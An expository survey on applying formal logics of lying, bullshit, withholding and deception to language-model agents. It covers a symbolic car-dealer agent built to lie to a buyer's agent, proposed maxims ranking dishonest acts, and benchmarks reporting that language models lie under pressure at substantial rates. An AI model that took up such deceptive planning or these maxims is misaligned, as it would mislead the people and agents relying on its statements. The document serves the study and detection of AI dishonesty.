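# Applying symbolic models of lying and deception to language-model agents

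## Agents that store their beliefs and agents that do not

Multi-agent systems are collections of programs that act for different people or firms and deal with one another by sending messages. For example, a seller's agent might tell a buyer's agent that a batch of parts passed inspection. If the buyer later complains, someone must decide whether that message was a lie. Checking the parts will not settle the question, because the seller's agent may have passed on a report that turned out to be wrong.

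Whether a statement is a lie, in the ordinary sense, depends on the speaker's beliefs and intentions. Under the traditional definition given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), a speaker lies by making a statement to someone, believing it is false and intending that person to believe it. The statement doesn't have to be false, and the listener doesn't have to believe it. The encyclopedia cites a story by Jean-Paul Sartre in which a prisoner tells his interrogators that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery, thinking this is untrue. The comrade happens to be there, but the prisoner has still lied. If deception means causing a false belief in the listener, however, a failed attempt does not count as deception.

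Under the traditional definition, nobody can lie to a listener they believe is not a person, and the encyclopedia gives robots as one example of a non-person. This condition must change before the definition can apply to software. Researchers in multi-agent systems replaced "person" with "agent" and kept most of the rest of the definition.

### Checking a symbolic agent

A symbolic agent is a program whose knowledge takes the form of logical sentences. It keeps the sentences it holds true in a belief base, which another program can read, and it usually stores its goals in a similar form. A checker can therefore classify the seller's message about the parts mechanically, by looking up its content, passed(batch7), in the seller's belief base. If the base contains ¬passed(batch7), where ¬ means "not", the seller asserted something it held false, and the message was a lie if the seller's goals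 included getting the buyer to believe the batch passed. If the base contains neither sentence, the seller had no view on the matter, and the technical term for its statement is bullshit. If the base contains passed(batch7), the message was honest, even if the batch actually failed.

Sarkadi, Panisson and colleagues (2019), in *Modelling Deception Using Theory of Mind in Multi-Agent Systems*, built an agent of this type that sets out to deceive. They wrote it in Jason, a language for programming agents in terms of beliefs, desires and plans, and their worked example is a car sale. Ivan, the buyer's agent, wants to know whether a BMW is safe. Donald, the dealer's agent, has a program that contains the following:

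- beliefs that the BMW is not safe, that it is not a car to buy, and that any safe car is a car to buy: ¬safe(bmw), ¬buy(bmw), safe(X) → buy(X)
- a desire that Ivan believe buy(bmw)
- a model of Ivan's mind, in which Ivan also accepts safe(X) → buy(X) but does not yet know whether the BMW is safe

When Ivan asks, Donald's program tries each possible answer on its model of Ivan. "Not safe" gives Ivan no reason to buy. "Safe", combined with the rule Ivan accepts, yields buy(bmw), which matches the desire. The program then estimates its chance of success by multiplying three numbers: how far Ivan trusts Donald, how skilled Donald is at reading that trust, and how confident Donald is in its model of Ivan. In the example each is 0.8, so the estimate is 0.51. A dealer with the "reckless" profile goes ahead at anything from 0.25 upwards, while a "cautious" one wants at least 0.75. This Donald is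 reckless and answers that the car is safe. (The three numbers are stipulations; Sarkadi and colleagues offer no way of computing them.)

The rule that sends the answer fires when Ivan has no opinion about the answer yet and would infer the desired conclusion from it, and the estimate passes the threshold. The rule does not check Donald's own belief about the car. If the belief base had contained safe(bmw), the same rule would have produced an honest answer, and if it had contained neither safe(bmw) nor ¬safe(bmw), the rule would have produced bullshit. The answer is a lie only because the belief base contains ¬safe(bmw), so a checker who had the message and the rule but not the belief base could not tell that it was a lie. The fallback rule, used when the estimate is too low, does look up the sentence in the belief base and reports what it finds, or answers "I don't know" if it finds nothing.

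Sarkadi and colleagues use the word deception for an agent's attempt to make another agent believe something the first believes is false, for the sake of some further goal. They call the deception successful once the target holds the false belief. Jason also helps an investigator check for success, because it tags each belief an agent acquires with its source, as in safe(car1)[source(seller)]. The investigator can see what the buyer came to believe and who supplied the belief.

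### What a language-model agent consists of

A language-model agent consists of a language model, which acts through messages and tool calls, and its prompt, memory and tools. The model is a neural network that generates text by repeatedly predicting a likely next token, which is a word or piece of a word. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (Bădică, Bădică and colleagues, 2025) compares these systems with the older symbolic ones and describes their design as scaffolding, in which developers surround a general-purpose model with parts that give it a role, let it keep notes, help it plan and connect it to outside software. If the seller is a language-model agent, the checker has to search for the sentence about batch 7.

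A language model has no belief store in its weights, the billions of numbers adjusted during training. A classical knowledge base offers two operations, "Tell", which adds a sentence, and "Ask", which queries the store. A language model answers questions, so it appears to support "Ask", but Bădică and colleagues point out that it has no proper "Tell". If a user tells a model that Google has a new chief executive, the weights don't change, because there is no database to update. The user can keep the fact in the prompt, where it lasts for the session, or a developer can retrain the model, which is expensive and changes much else in it.

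The prompt is readable, and an operator may well have pasted the inspection report into it. Reading it shows what text the model received, but not whether the model takes that text as true. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that a change of context can alter what a model believes, start it playing a role, or give it a reason to mislead, and that an observer will struggle to tell which has happened. A prompt that describes a seller whose parts never fail could have any of these effects.

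A language-model agent's memory is the closest thing it has to a belief base. Many agents write notes to a file and retrieve them later, and a program can read the file. When Donald's fallback rule looks up safe(bmw), the stored sentence determines the answer. But a retrieved note is only added to the language model's prompt, and the model may follow, misread or ignore it. Some notes are also the model's own earlier output, so the file can contain insincere statements that look the same as the others.

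Tool logs are better evidence. If the log shows that the seller's agent queried the inspection database and got back "failed", the agent received that information, though we still have to infer that it believed it. Tool calls also provide actions to compare with the agent's words. Smith and colleagues consider an action that contradicts the speaker's assertion the most convincing sign of deceptive intent, and a model that only chats takes almost no actions apart from its words. If an agent reports a pass while booking a second inspection, the booking counts against its report.

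Another possible source of evidence about a model's beliefs is the text it produces, including any reasoning it writes out before it answers. The software usually picks each token at random from a range of likely ones, so the same question may get "passed" on one run and "failed" on the next. It is easy to detect such a contradiction but much harder to tell which answer was the model's belief.

Goals raise the same difficulty. Smith and colleagues describe belief, desire and action as a triad in which any two can be used to guess the third. We can usually guess that an animal is acting from hunger or fear, so its behaviour reveals something about its beliefs. With a language model, both beliefs and desires are uncertain. Sarkadi's team avoided this problem because they specified Donald's desire themselves.

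None of this proves that language models lack beliefs. Some philosophers hold that a belief requires an internal representation of what the believer holds true. Smith and colleagues instead follow Daniel Dennett, who holds that a system has a belief to the extent that treating it as having one predicts what it does. An agent with a belief base meets both definitions, because its stored sentences are representations and also drive its behaviour. For a language model, Dennett's definition is easier to test. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) concludes that categories such as deception describe a model usefully only if the beliefs elicited from it predict its actions.

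### Assertions, promises and sincerity

A checker also needs to know what kind of message it is checking. Speech act theory, the branch of philosophy that treats speaking as a way of acting, distinguishes assertions from promises. An assertion presents its content as true, as "the parts passed inspection" normally does. A promise commits the speaker to a future action, such as replacing any part that fails. An assertion is sincere if the speaker believes it, even if it is false, and a promise is sincere if the speaker intends to keep it, even if it later goes unkept.

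The same words can perform different acts. *Toolsuite for Implementing Multiagent Systems Based on Communication Protocols* (Chopra, Christie and Singh, 2025) gives the example of a football match, where saying "foul" makes something a foul only if the referee says it. In commerce, a "quote" may be the last price on an exchange or an offer to sell, and "passed inspection" may report a test result or amount to a warranty.

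The older agent languages labelled every message with the act it performed, and they ruled out dishonesty. The Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language (KQML) treated agents as knowledge bases that tell each other facts. Its successor came from the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), whose *Communicative Act Library Specification* (2002) uses a modal logic of belief and intention. Under this specification, an agent may send an "inform" message only if it believes the content, intends the receiver to believe it too, and does not think the receiver already knows whether it is true. "Agree", the act closest to a promise, is an "inform" whose content is the sender's own intention to act. According to a footnote, an agent might not want to be sincere, for instance when it has confidential information to protect, but such cases are "beyond the current scope of this specification".

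Under these rules, a seller that lies violates the standard, but nothing in its message shows it. Chopra and colleagues call this approach "mentalist" and consider it unsuited to agents that different parties build and run, because such agents hide their internal representations from one another.

The protocols that connect language-model agents today no longer require sincerity, and they leave most other questions of meaning open. Two of the best known are Agent2Agent (A2A), for messages between agents, and the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools. *A Layered Protocol Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (2025) observes that they standardise a message's outer format but not its meaning. A2A is also designed to let agents work together without revealing their memory or internal logic, as IBM's *What is A2A protocol (Agent2Agent)?* explains. A buyer's agent may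 therefore receive a plain English sentence from a sender it cannot inspect, and have to work out whether the sentence is a report, an offer or a promise. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the classical categories to sort the free-form dialogue of language-model agents playing the game Among Us.

### Three kinds of definition

Definitions of dishonesty for agents fall into three kinds, and each asks for different evidence.

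A mentalistic definition refers to what the speaker believes and intends, so a checker needs evidence of both. A behavioural definition refers only to what the speaker does and what this causes in the hearer, so the checker needs a record of the messages, the facts, and the hearer's beliefs before and after. A commitment-based definition refers to the public obligations a message creates and whether the debtor meets them, so the checker needs the message log, an agreed rule for which messages create which obligations, and a record of what happened afterwards. Commitment-based definitions suit commerce well. In Chopra and colleagues' account, a seller's offer creates a commitment, and the buyer's acceptance leaves the buyer owing the price and the seller owing the goods, whatever either agent privately believed or intended.

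Different definitions can classify the same message differently. Suppose the seller's agent believes that batch 7 failed but reports a pass so that the buyer will believe it, and the buyer's agent checks the public register and doesn't believe the report. The seller lied under a mentalistic definition, but there was no deception under a behavioural definition that requires a false belief. If the parties treat such a report as a warranty, the seller has broken a commitment once anyone shows that the parts failed, regardless of what either party believed.

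The car dealer example can also produce the reverse case. If Donald has the cautious profile and Ivan's trust is lowered to 0.4, the estimate drops to 0.26 and Donald tells the truth. But Ivan has the "sceptical" profile, as he did in the original sale, and a sceptic accepts an answer only if its trust in the speaker is at least 0.75. Ivan's original trust of 0.8 met that threshold. At 0.4, the program has Ivan assume the opposite of what Donald says, so he ends up believing the car is safe. Sarkadi and colleagues call this unintended deception. A definition that counted only false beliefs in the hearer would class Donald as a deceiver, even though checking the belief base would show that he did not intend to deceive.

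Language-model agents do not store their beliefs as sentences that a mentalistic checker can inspect, so the checker needs a substitute. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) places customer-service agents between a customer and a company whose interests diverge. It scores a round only if a neutral check first confirms that the agent knows what the company owes the customer. The agent's answer to this check replaces the stored sentence as evidence of what the agent believes. How reliable that evidence is depends on whether the model still believes the same thing a few turns later, under pressure to save the company money.

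It is hard to define deception without referring to belief. *The Secret Agenda* (2025) tries to define it by observable behaviour and to stay agnostic about what a model believes. But its first criterion, misrepresenting reality, includes "knowingly false information", and applying the word "knowingly" requires some view of what the model knew. Without that word, it is difficult to distinguish a seller's agent that makes a false claim because it misread the inspection report from one that read the report correctly and makes the same claim.

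## The modal-logic definitions of lying, bullshit and withholding

Batch 7 failing, the seller's agent believing that it failed, and the seller's agent wanting the buyer to think it passed are three different things. Expressing the differences requires more than ordinary propositional logic, in which a sentence is simply true or false. Modal logic adds operators such as B_a, where B_a p means that agent a believes p. *A Formal Account of Dishonesty* (Sakama, Caminada and Herzig, 2015) gives the fullest set of definitions in this style, using a logic called BIC that has operators for belief, intention and communication.

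### Belief and possible worlds

Modal logicians usually explain belief using possible worlds. A possible world is a complete way things could be, in which every sentence is either true or false. Each agent has an accessibility relation, which links a world to the worlds that fit the agent's beliefs there. The agent believes a sentence if it is true in all the linked worlds. Suppose the only open question is whether batch 7 passed, so there are two worlds. If the seller's agent has access only to the world where the batch failed, it believes ¬passed(batch7). If it has access to both, it believes neither passed(batch7) nor its negation. An agent can believe something false because the actual world need not be accessible to it.

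BIC uses the standard axioms for belief, a system known as KD45:

- K: B_a p ∧ B_a(p → q) → B_a q. An agent that believes p, and believes that p implies q, also believes q.
- D: ¬B_a ⊥, where ⊥ is a contradiction. An agent never believes a contradiction, so it cannot believe both p and ¬p.
- 4: B_a p → B_a B_a p. An agent that believes p believes that it does.
- 5: ¬B_a p → B_a ¬B_a p. An agent that does not believe p believes that it does not.

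Another rule makes every agent believe every theorem of the logic. Axioms D, 4 and 5 each correspond to a condition on the accessibility relation. D, for example, holds when every world has at least one world accessible from it. Finding out whether a language model's answers obey these axioms requires testing the model.

The other two operators are I_a, for what agent a intends, and C_ab, for what a communicates to b. Communication can be verbal or nonverbal, and b receives the message the moment a sends it. Both operators obey K, D and the rule about theorems, so an agent cannot intend a contradiction, and an agent that communicates p also communicates everything that follows logically from p. Bridge axioms connect the operators to belief. If an agent intends p, it believes that it intends p (I_a p → B_a I_a p), and if it communicates p, it believes that it communicates p (C_ab p → B_a C_ab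 p). Similar axioms cover what the agent does not intend or communicate.

For any sentence σ, a statement is sincere if a communicates σ to b and believes it (C_ab σ ∧ B_a σ). The statement is also intentional if a intends b to believe σ (I_a B_b σ).

### Lies

A lie puts a belief in ¬σ where the sincere statement had a belief in σ:

C_ab σ ∧ B_a ¬σ ∧ I_a B_b σ

In words, the three clauses are "a communicates σ to b", "a believes that σ is false" and "a intends that b believe σ". Sakama and colleagues took the definition from the philosopher James Mahon, who examined twelve definitions of lying and favoured two. Heidenreich (2016), in *The formal-logical characterisation of lies, deception, and associated notions*, checked several formal definitions against conditions from the philosophical literature. For lying, these are the conditions of the traditional definition. Barry O'Neill's 2003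 formula, C_ab σ ∧ B_a ¬σ, does not meet the intention condition, because his rules for communication imply only that a wants b to think a believes σ. Martin Caminada's 2009 formula does not include a hearer. The three-clause formula, which Sakama, Caminada and Herzig had already published in 2010, was the first to meet every condition.

Philosophers still dispute the intention clause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a witness who gives false testimony out of fear of the defendant, without intending that anyone in the courtroom believe it. Many philosophers call this a lie, but it does not fit the formula, because I_a B_b σ is false. A software counterpart would be an agent that enters "passed" in a mandatory field only because the form rejects a blank. The clause usefully excludes other cases, such as a servant who tells a visitor "Madam is not at home" when both understand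 this to mean that the visit is inconvenient.

Mahon's other favoured definition allows for a hearer who already knows the truth. In Sakama and colleagues' version of his example, an FBI agent is working undercover in a criminal organisation, and the boss has found out. The boss tells the agent that there are no informants in the organisation. He cannot intend the agent to believe this, since the agent is an informant. He can only intend the agent to believe that the boss believes it:

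C_ab σ ∧ B_a ¬σ ∧ I_a B_b B_a σ

Under Mahon's wider definition, a statement is a lie if it meets either formula. A seller's agent is in the boss's position if it knows that the buyer has already seen the failed result in a public register. It can still try to look mistaken rather than dishonest by reporting a pass. The two formulas are closely related, because if stating σ also communicates that one believes σ, as speech act theorists often assume, then the boss has told an ordinary lie with the content B_a σ.

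Liars usually want something further. For a lie about σ with the objective φ, Sakama and colleagues give this formula:

I_a B_b φ ∧ ¬B_a B_b φ ∧ B_a B_b(σ → φ) ∧ B_a ¬σ ∧ C_ab σ

In their example, a salesperson intends a customer to believe that a product is worth buying (φ) and does not think the customer believes this yet. The salesperson thinks the customer accepts that high-quality products are worth buying, and says that this product is high-quality (σ) while believing that it is not. Donald, the car dealer's agent, fits the same pattern, with safe(bmw) as σ and buy(bmw) as φ, although the rule that sent its answer did not check whether Donald believed the BMW was not safe (B_a ¬σ).

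The formula does not require a to intend that b believe σ itself. Sakama and colleagues mention a woman who falsely tells a telephone salesperson that she has something on the stove. She does not care whether he believes this, as long as he concludes that she cannot talk.

### Bullshit, withholding and half-truths

The formula for bullshit is

C_ab σ ∧ ¬B_a σ ∧ ¬B_a ¬σ

or "a communicates σ to b, a does not believe σ, and a does not believe that σ is false". The idea comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who considered indifference to the truth the essence of bullshit. Sakama and colleagues' example is a financial consultant, paid by the hour, who recommends shares without knowing whether they are a good investment. The consultant only needs the client to think the advice is expert. A salesperson on commission, equally ignorant of the product, does want the customer to believe that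 it is good. Adding I_a B_b σ gives this second form, intentional bullshit. Neither formula captures Frankfurt's indifference, only the lack of a belief, so an agent that cares about the truth and is guessing also meets them.

An agent cannot bullshit about its own beliefs, because under axioms 4 and 5 it always believes either that it holds a given belief or that it does not. The conjunction of two bullshit statements can be a lie. Suppose the seller's agent believes that batch 7 or batch 8 failed but has no idea which. Then "batch 7 passed" and "batch 8 passed" are each bullshit. The agent believes that "both passed" is false, so saying it is a lie if the agent intends the buyer to believe it.

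Withholding information is defined by what a does not send:

¬C_ab σ ∧ B_a σ ∧ I_a ¬B_b σ

The definition of withholding is "a does not communicate σ to b, a believes σ, and a intends that b not believe σ". A job applicant who keeps quiet about a criminal record and a householder who won't tell a robber where the valuables are both meet this definition. The intention distinguishes withholding from merely not mentioning something.

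The encyclopedia notes that silence can be a lie rather than withholding if the parties have agreed that it stands for a statement. It cites a Californian juror whom a court found guilty of perjury for not raising his hand. Similarly, van Ditmarsch (2011) writes in *The Ditmarsch Tale of Wonders* that under a protocol everyone knows, an agent can lie by failing to act when it should have. For example, if a protocol treats no reply by noon as "no defects found", silence at noon counts as that message.

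A half-truth needs the longest formula, because the speaker believes the statement σ and wants the hearer to draw a false conclusion δ from it:

C_ab σ ∧ B_a σ ∧ I_a B_b σ ∧ ¬B_a B_b δ ∧ B_a B_b(σ → δ) ∧ B_a ¬δ ∧ ¬C_ab ¬δ ∧ I_a B_b δ

The first three clauses make σ an intentional sincere statement. The rest require that a does not think b already believes δ, thinks b takes σ to imply δ, believes that δ is false, does not tell b so, and intends b to believe δ. In Sakama and colleagues' example, John tells Mary that he has a permanent job, hoping she will infer that he has a stable income and marry him. He has the job but believes the company is about to go bankrupt.

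These categories overlap. Anyone who lies about σ also withholds ¬σ, since D rules out communicating both σ and ¬σ, and the liar intends b not to believe ¬σ. Anyone who tells a half-truth also withholds ¬δ. A checker that counts acts of each kind will therefore count every lie and half-truth again as withholding.

### Three results and their proofs

A lie joined to an intentional sincere statement is a lie. Suppose a lies to b about λ and sincerely states σ, intending b to believe it. By K for communication, a communicates λ ∧ σ. Since a believes ¬λ, which implies ¬(λ ∧ σ), a also believes ¬(λ ∧ σ) by K for belief. By K for intention and belief, a intends b to believe λ ∧ σ. These are the three clauses of a lie about λ ∧ σ. The proof does not use a's belief in σ, so a lie joined to intentional bullshit is also a lie.

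The converse does not hold. An applicant who can only type but claims skill in both typing and technical writing lies about the combined claim, but not about typing. Likewise, an inspection report with forty honest lines and one lie is a lie as a whole, and a checker must test each line to find the lie.

In BIC, a liar believes that it is lying. From C_ab σ, a bridge axiom gives B_a C_ab σ. From B_a ¬σ, axiom 4 gives B_a B_a ¬σ. From I_a B_b σ, the bridge axiom for intention gives B_a I_a B_b σ. By K, a believes the conjunction of all three conditions, so it believes that it is lying. An agent in BIC therefore cannot lie without being aware of its own intention.

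Every intentional statement is exactly one of sincere, a lie or bullshit. Suppose a communicates σ and intends b to believe it. The statement is sincere if a believes σ, a lie if a believes ¬σ, and intentional bullshit if a believes neither. Propositional logic is enough to show that these cases cover every intentional statement. Axiom D prevents an agent from believing both σ and ¬σ, so the same message cannot be both sincere and a lie. Once a checker has established the message and the intention, it only has to determine which of the three belief states the speaker was in. However, a verdict of "sincere" does not rule out dishonesty, because half-truths also fall into that category.

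### Why deception needs a cause

Deception, unlike lying, has to succeed, so its definition must require b's belief to result from something a did. O'Neill defined deception as I_a B_b σ ∧ B_a ¬σ ∧ B_b σ, and Sakama and colleagues object that a could then deceive b without doing anything. Adding an action to the conjunction is not enough, because the action might not cause the belief. Heidenreich describes an estate agent who dresses to look experienced, but whose customer believes in the agent's expertise only because a friend vouched for it.

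Sakama and colleagues therefore add an operator ⇒, where p ⇒ q means that q is a consequence of p. Deception by lying is then

(C_ab σ ∧ B_a ¬σ ∧ I_a B_b σ) ⇒ B_b σ

They define deception by intentional bullshit, by withholding and by half-truth in the same way. The operator also covers a lie that sustains a belief b already had. To apply it, a checker needs to know why b believes σ, and a new fact, such as the friend's recommendation, can overturn a conclusion that was reasonable before. Sakama and Caminada (2010), in *The Many Faces of Deception*, call this kind of reasoning nonmonotonic. Sobel (2019), in *Lying and Deception in Games*, separates lying from deception in game theory in much the same way. In Sobel's account, lying depends on accepted meanings for messages, and only deception requires a model of how the audience interprets them.

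The formula does not require σ to be false. Sartre's prisoner lied, and his interrogators acted on what he said. If they believed him, he meets the formula's conditions even though the belief he caused was true. Sakama and colleagues describe deception in prose as causing a false belief, and adding ¬σ to the formula would make it match that description.

### A ranking of dishonest acts

Sakama and colleagues also propose six maxims for dishonest agents. Under three of them, an agent should lie, bullshit and withhold as little as its objective requires. The other three form a ranking: never lie if bullshit will do, never lie or bullshit if withholding will do, and never do any of these if a half-truth will do. The moral reason is that a liar plants a belief it considers false, whereas a bullshitter does not know whether the belief is false. The practical reasons are that big lies are easier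 to detect and restrict what the liar can say later. No maxim limits the size of half-truths, because a longer one gives the hearer more true information.

If agents follow the ranking, one lapse is evidence about others. A lawyer's agent that presents only the favourable facts may still be trustworthy when it makes a direct statement, while an agent caught lying deserves no trust. This inference depends on the agent following the maxims, and a buyer dealing with an unfamiliar agent has no particular reason to think that it does. The ranking also leaves out consequences, although a half-truth about a car's brakes can do more harm than a lie about its paint.

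A more serious problem with the formal versions of the maxims is that no agent can break them. The maxims about lying forbid a lie with the objective φ under certain conditions, one of which is that a believes "if I tell this lie, b believes φ". But if a tells such a lie, a believes that it is telling it, by axioms 4 and 5 and the bridge axioms, and therefore believes that b believes φ, by K. The definition of lying with an objective requires that a not believe this, so the forbidden case is already a contradiction. The same argument applies to the maxims about bullshit and withholding. The problem arises because BIC does not distinguish what b believes before the message from what b believes after it. Sakama and colleagues remark that a temporal or dynamic logic would be better suited to changes in the hearer's beliefs.

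### Lies as updates

Dynamic epistemic logic treats a message as an operation that turns one possible-worlds model into another. Van Ditmarsch calls an announcement of φ truthful if the speaker a believes φ, lying if a believes ¬φ, and bluffing if a believes neither. All three have the same effect on a credulous hearer b, who loses access to every world in which a does not believe φ. The speaker's accessibility relation does not change.

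Suppose batch 7 failed and the seller's agent knows it. The buyer's agent knows that the seller knows the result, but has no belief about what the result is. The buyer therefore has access to a world where the batch passed and one where it failed. When the seller announces a pass, the buyer loses access to the world where the batch failed. The buyer now believes that the batch passed and that the seller believes so too, while the seller still believes that it failed. This follows the general rule in one of van Ditmarsch's axioms, that after a lie the hearer has the beliefs it would have if it took the announcement to be truthful.

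An update can also show how a lie leads an honest agent into error. In a riddle that van Ditmarsch analyses, Anne and Bill each receive a natural number, and both know that the numbers are consecutive. Anne has 2 and Bill has 3. Anne says truthfully that she does not know Bill's number. Bill then says that he knows hers, which is a lie, because she could have 2 or 4. Anne works out that Bill could know her number only if his were 1, so she announces in good faith, but wrongly, that she knows it. Bill infers from her announcement that she has 2.

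An update can make a hearer's beliefs inconsistent if the hearer already believes the opposite of the message. A credulous buyer that believes the batch failed loses access to every world when the seller announces that it passed. An agent with no accessible worlds believes every sentence, including contradictions, so axiom D no longer holds. Van Ditmarsch gives two alternatives, in which the hearer either rejects messages it considers impossible or revises its beliefs to fit them. Ongaratto and van Ditmarsch (2026), in *The Dynamic Turn in Paraconsistency*, use a logic in which a sentence can be both true and false. In this logic, if a card player hears an opponent claim to have a card and then deny it, the player keeps at least one accessible world and can resolve the contradiction once the opponent shows the card.

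Dynamic logics model the hearer in this detail but simplify the speaker. Van Ditmarsch leaves out the intention to deceive. *On the Logic of Lying* goes further by treating the speaker as an observer outside the model whose beliefs the listeners take to be the truth, so a lie is just a false announcement. *True Lies* (Ågotnes, van Ditmarsch and Wang, 2016) uses a similar definition to study lies that become true when told. For example, if the batch failed and the buyer is undecided about whether it passed, the sentence "either the batch passed or you believe it passed" is false when the buyer hears it. A buyer that accepts the sentence concludes that the batch passed, which makes the second half true.

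### Checking a belief base, and correcting a mistake

Icard, Bourgne and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Moral Evaluation of Speech Acts*, built a working checker in Answer Set Programming, a form of logic programming. It compares an assertion with the speaker's belief base and with the facts, which gives four possible results:

| | Content true | Content false |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker believes it | objective truth | erroneous truth |
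| Speaker does not believe it | erroneous lie | objective lie |

Sartre's prisoner told an erroneous lie, meaning that he said something he believed was false but was actually true. The checker does not represent an intention to deceive, and it classes an assertion as dishonest whenever the speaker does not believe it. It therefore counts a speaker with no opinion as a liar and cannot distinguish bullshit from lying.

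In *Honest but Wrong*, Icard, Bourgne and colleagues (2026) extend the checker to speakers who change their minds. Their example is a legal assistant who tells a client, in good faith, that the deadline for an appeal is 30 days, and then learns that it is 15. The first statement does not become a lie, because the checker compares it with what the assistant believed when making it. They prove that a rule against dishonest statements never requires the assistant to correct the mistake. They therefore add a second rule, which an agent breaks if it no longer believes an earlier assertion, thinks the other party still finds it credible, and does not retract it. This rule needs no evidence of intention, whereas in BIC the assistant's later silence would be withholding only if the assistant intended the client not to learn the right deadline.

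### Limits of the logic and what it leaves to be supplied

Sakama and colleagues acknowledge that agents in BIC believe every logical consequence of their beliefs. An agent that believes each entry in a long test log, and also believes the pass criteria, therefore believes the verdict they imply. BIC cannot represent an agent that wrongly reports a pass because it failed to work out the verdict. Communication has the same defect, because an agent that communicates some statements also communicates everything they imply. A seller that sends the whole log and the criteria has communicated the failure and so cannot have withheld it, even if it buried the relevant entry.

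BIC also cannot express expectations, promises or obligations. A checker can use it to describe a seller that withheld a failed test, but not to say that the seller owed the buyer the result. A seller that says "we intend to replace any part that fails" without intending to can be lying about its intention, but BIC cannot express the obligation that a promise would create.

Nor do the formulas provide a way of finding out whether their clauses hold. For a language-model agent, that information has to come from elsewhere:

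| Definition | What must come from outside |
|---|---|
| Lie | The content of the message; evidence that a believes it is false; evidence that a intends b to believe it |
| Lie about one's own belief | The content of the message; evidence that a believes it is false; evidence that a intends b to think a believes it |
| Lie with an objective | The content of the message; evidence that a believes it is false; a's further goal; what a thinks b believes and would infer |
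| Bullshit | The content of the message; evidence that a has no belief either way, which is more than a failure to find one |
| Withholding | A complete record of what a sent to b; evidence that a believes the missing sentence; evidence that a intends b not to believe it |
| Half-truth | The content of the message; evidence that a believes it; the false conclusion a wants b to draw; what a thinks b believes and would infer; a record showing that a did not correct the conclusion |
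| Deception by lying | Everything needed for a lie; b's resulting belief; evidence that the lie caused it; the facts, if the belief must be false |
| Lying announcement in dynamic epistemic logic | The content of the message; evidence that a believes it is false; b's beliefs beforehand; how b treats messages that contradict them |

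## Measuring what a language model believes

To determine whether the seller's agent lied about batch 7, a checker needs to know whether the agent believed that the batch passed (B_a passed(batch7)), believed that it did not (B_a ¬passed(batch7)), or held neither belief. The checker can read this from a symbolic agent's belief base, but has to estimate it for a language-model agent from what the model says and decides, from the numbers it computes internally, or from what it should have learned from its context and training.

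### Asking without pressure

The most direct method is to ask the model when it has no reason to mislead anyone, and to compare its answer with what it says under pressure. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, turned this into a test with 1,500 examples. Each example centres on a proposition with a gap in it, such as "The US poverty rate in 2020 {was/was not} above 5%". A pressure prompt gives the model a reason to fill the gap falsely, for example in a grant proposal or a press statement. The test has four steps:

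1. The model responds to the pressure prompt.
2. It answers three neutral questions about the same proposition and, if the gap has only two possible fillings, two indirect questions as well.
3. A second language model, acting as judge, works out how each response fills the gap. Vague wording such as "some people say" does not count as filling it.
4. An ordinary program compares the results.

If the neutral answers agree, the test treats them as the model's belief and counts a definite statement that contradicts them as a lie. If they conflict, the test records "no belief" and counts nothing the model says on the matter as a lie. It separately compares the belief with the correct answer. A model that gives the poverty rate as 4%, both in its neutral answers and in the statement being tested, is honest but inaccurate, because the rate was 11.4%.

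Ren and colleagues tested 30 models that were current in early 2025 but are now outdated. They list lie rates for ten of them, ranging from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. Models trained with more computation tended to have more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) and to be less honest (−0.60), so a test of factual accuracy cannot replace a test of honesty.

To check the procedure, the team labelled 150 examples by hand, and their labels matched its results in 86.4% of them. They also took GPT-4o out of its role after it had responded and asked whether what it had said was true. Its answers matched the test's result in 83.6% of the cases the test had classed as "honest" or "lie".

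Neutral questions work for facts that a model learned in training. The result for batch 7 exists only in the inspection database, so a model that has not seen the record has no belief about it to report. MASK includes a category for such cases, in which the prompt gives the model private facts and encourages it to give a false account of them. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) explains that these examples have no neutral questions because the facts are already in the prompt. The test assumes that the model believes these facts.

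MASK also does not measure the other clauses of the definitions. Ren and colleagues wrote the intention to mislead into their scenarios and did not check whether the model had it. A model that makes a definite statement without having a consistent belief might be bullshitting in the logical sense, but the published figures group such cases with refusals to answer. Counting these cases separately would still not measure bullshit, because inconsistent answers do not prove that the model has no belief.

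### Inferring one credence from many answers

A model that answers "passed" in seven runs out of ten seems to have a degree of belief rather than a plain yes or no. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Alex Smolin and Bryan Wilder treat this belief as a hidden credence, a number z between 0 and 1, and test whether a single value of z can explain many different outputs. They used 500 cases in each of three domains: patients who might have chronic kidney disease, players who might be werewolves in a game of hidden roles, and social science experiments in which either of two conditions might have produced the higher average.

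For each case, the researchers collected three estimates from the model of how likely the event was and thirteen decisions, such as whether to screen the patient. Twelve of the decisions came with a rule, and the researchers worded each rule in three equivalent ways. For example, they might tell the model to screen if the probability of disease is at least 33.3%, tell it that missing a case is twice as bad as a needless screening, or offer it a bet that gains two points if the patient is ill and loses one otherwise. An agent that maximises its expected payoff would use the same probability threshold under all three wordings.

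For these decisions, they use the formula

logit Pr(a = 1) = α + β[logit z − logit τ]

where a = 1 means that the model takes the action, τ is the threshold in the instruction, and logit x is ln(x/(1 − x)), the logarithm of the odds. The parameter α is a general leaning towards or against acting, and β is how sharply the choice depends on the gap between credence and threshold.

Suppose α = 0, β = 3 and the model's credence that the patient is ill is 0.8, which has a logit of 1.39. At a threshold of 0.5, whose logit is 0, the right-hand side is 3 × 1.39, or about 4.16, and the probability of acting is about 0.98. At a threshold of 0.9, whose logit is 2.20, the right-hand side is 3 × (1.39 − 2.20), or about −2.43, and the probability is about 0.08. A model with this credence should almost always screen the patient under the first instruction and rarely under the second.

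Smolin and Wilder fitted the parameters on some of the cases. On new cases, they inferred z from the model's estimates and used it to predict the model's decisions, then inferred z from the decisions and predicted the estimates. For highly capable models, concordance (the share of pairs of cases that the predictions put in the right order) was between 0.8 and 0.95, compared with 0.5 for guessing. R² (the share of the variation that the predictions account for) was between 60% and 90%. Adding a second hidden number did not help. For the most capable models, predictions also stayed accurate when they left a whole domain or style of wording out of the fitting.

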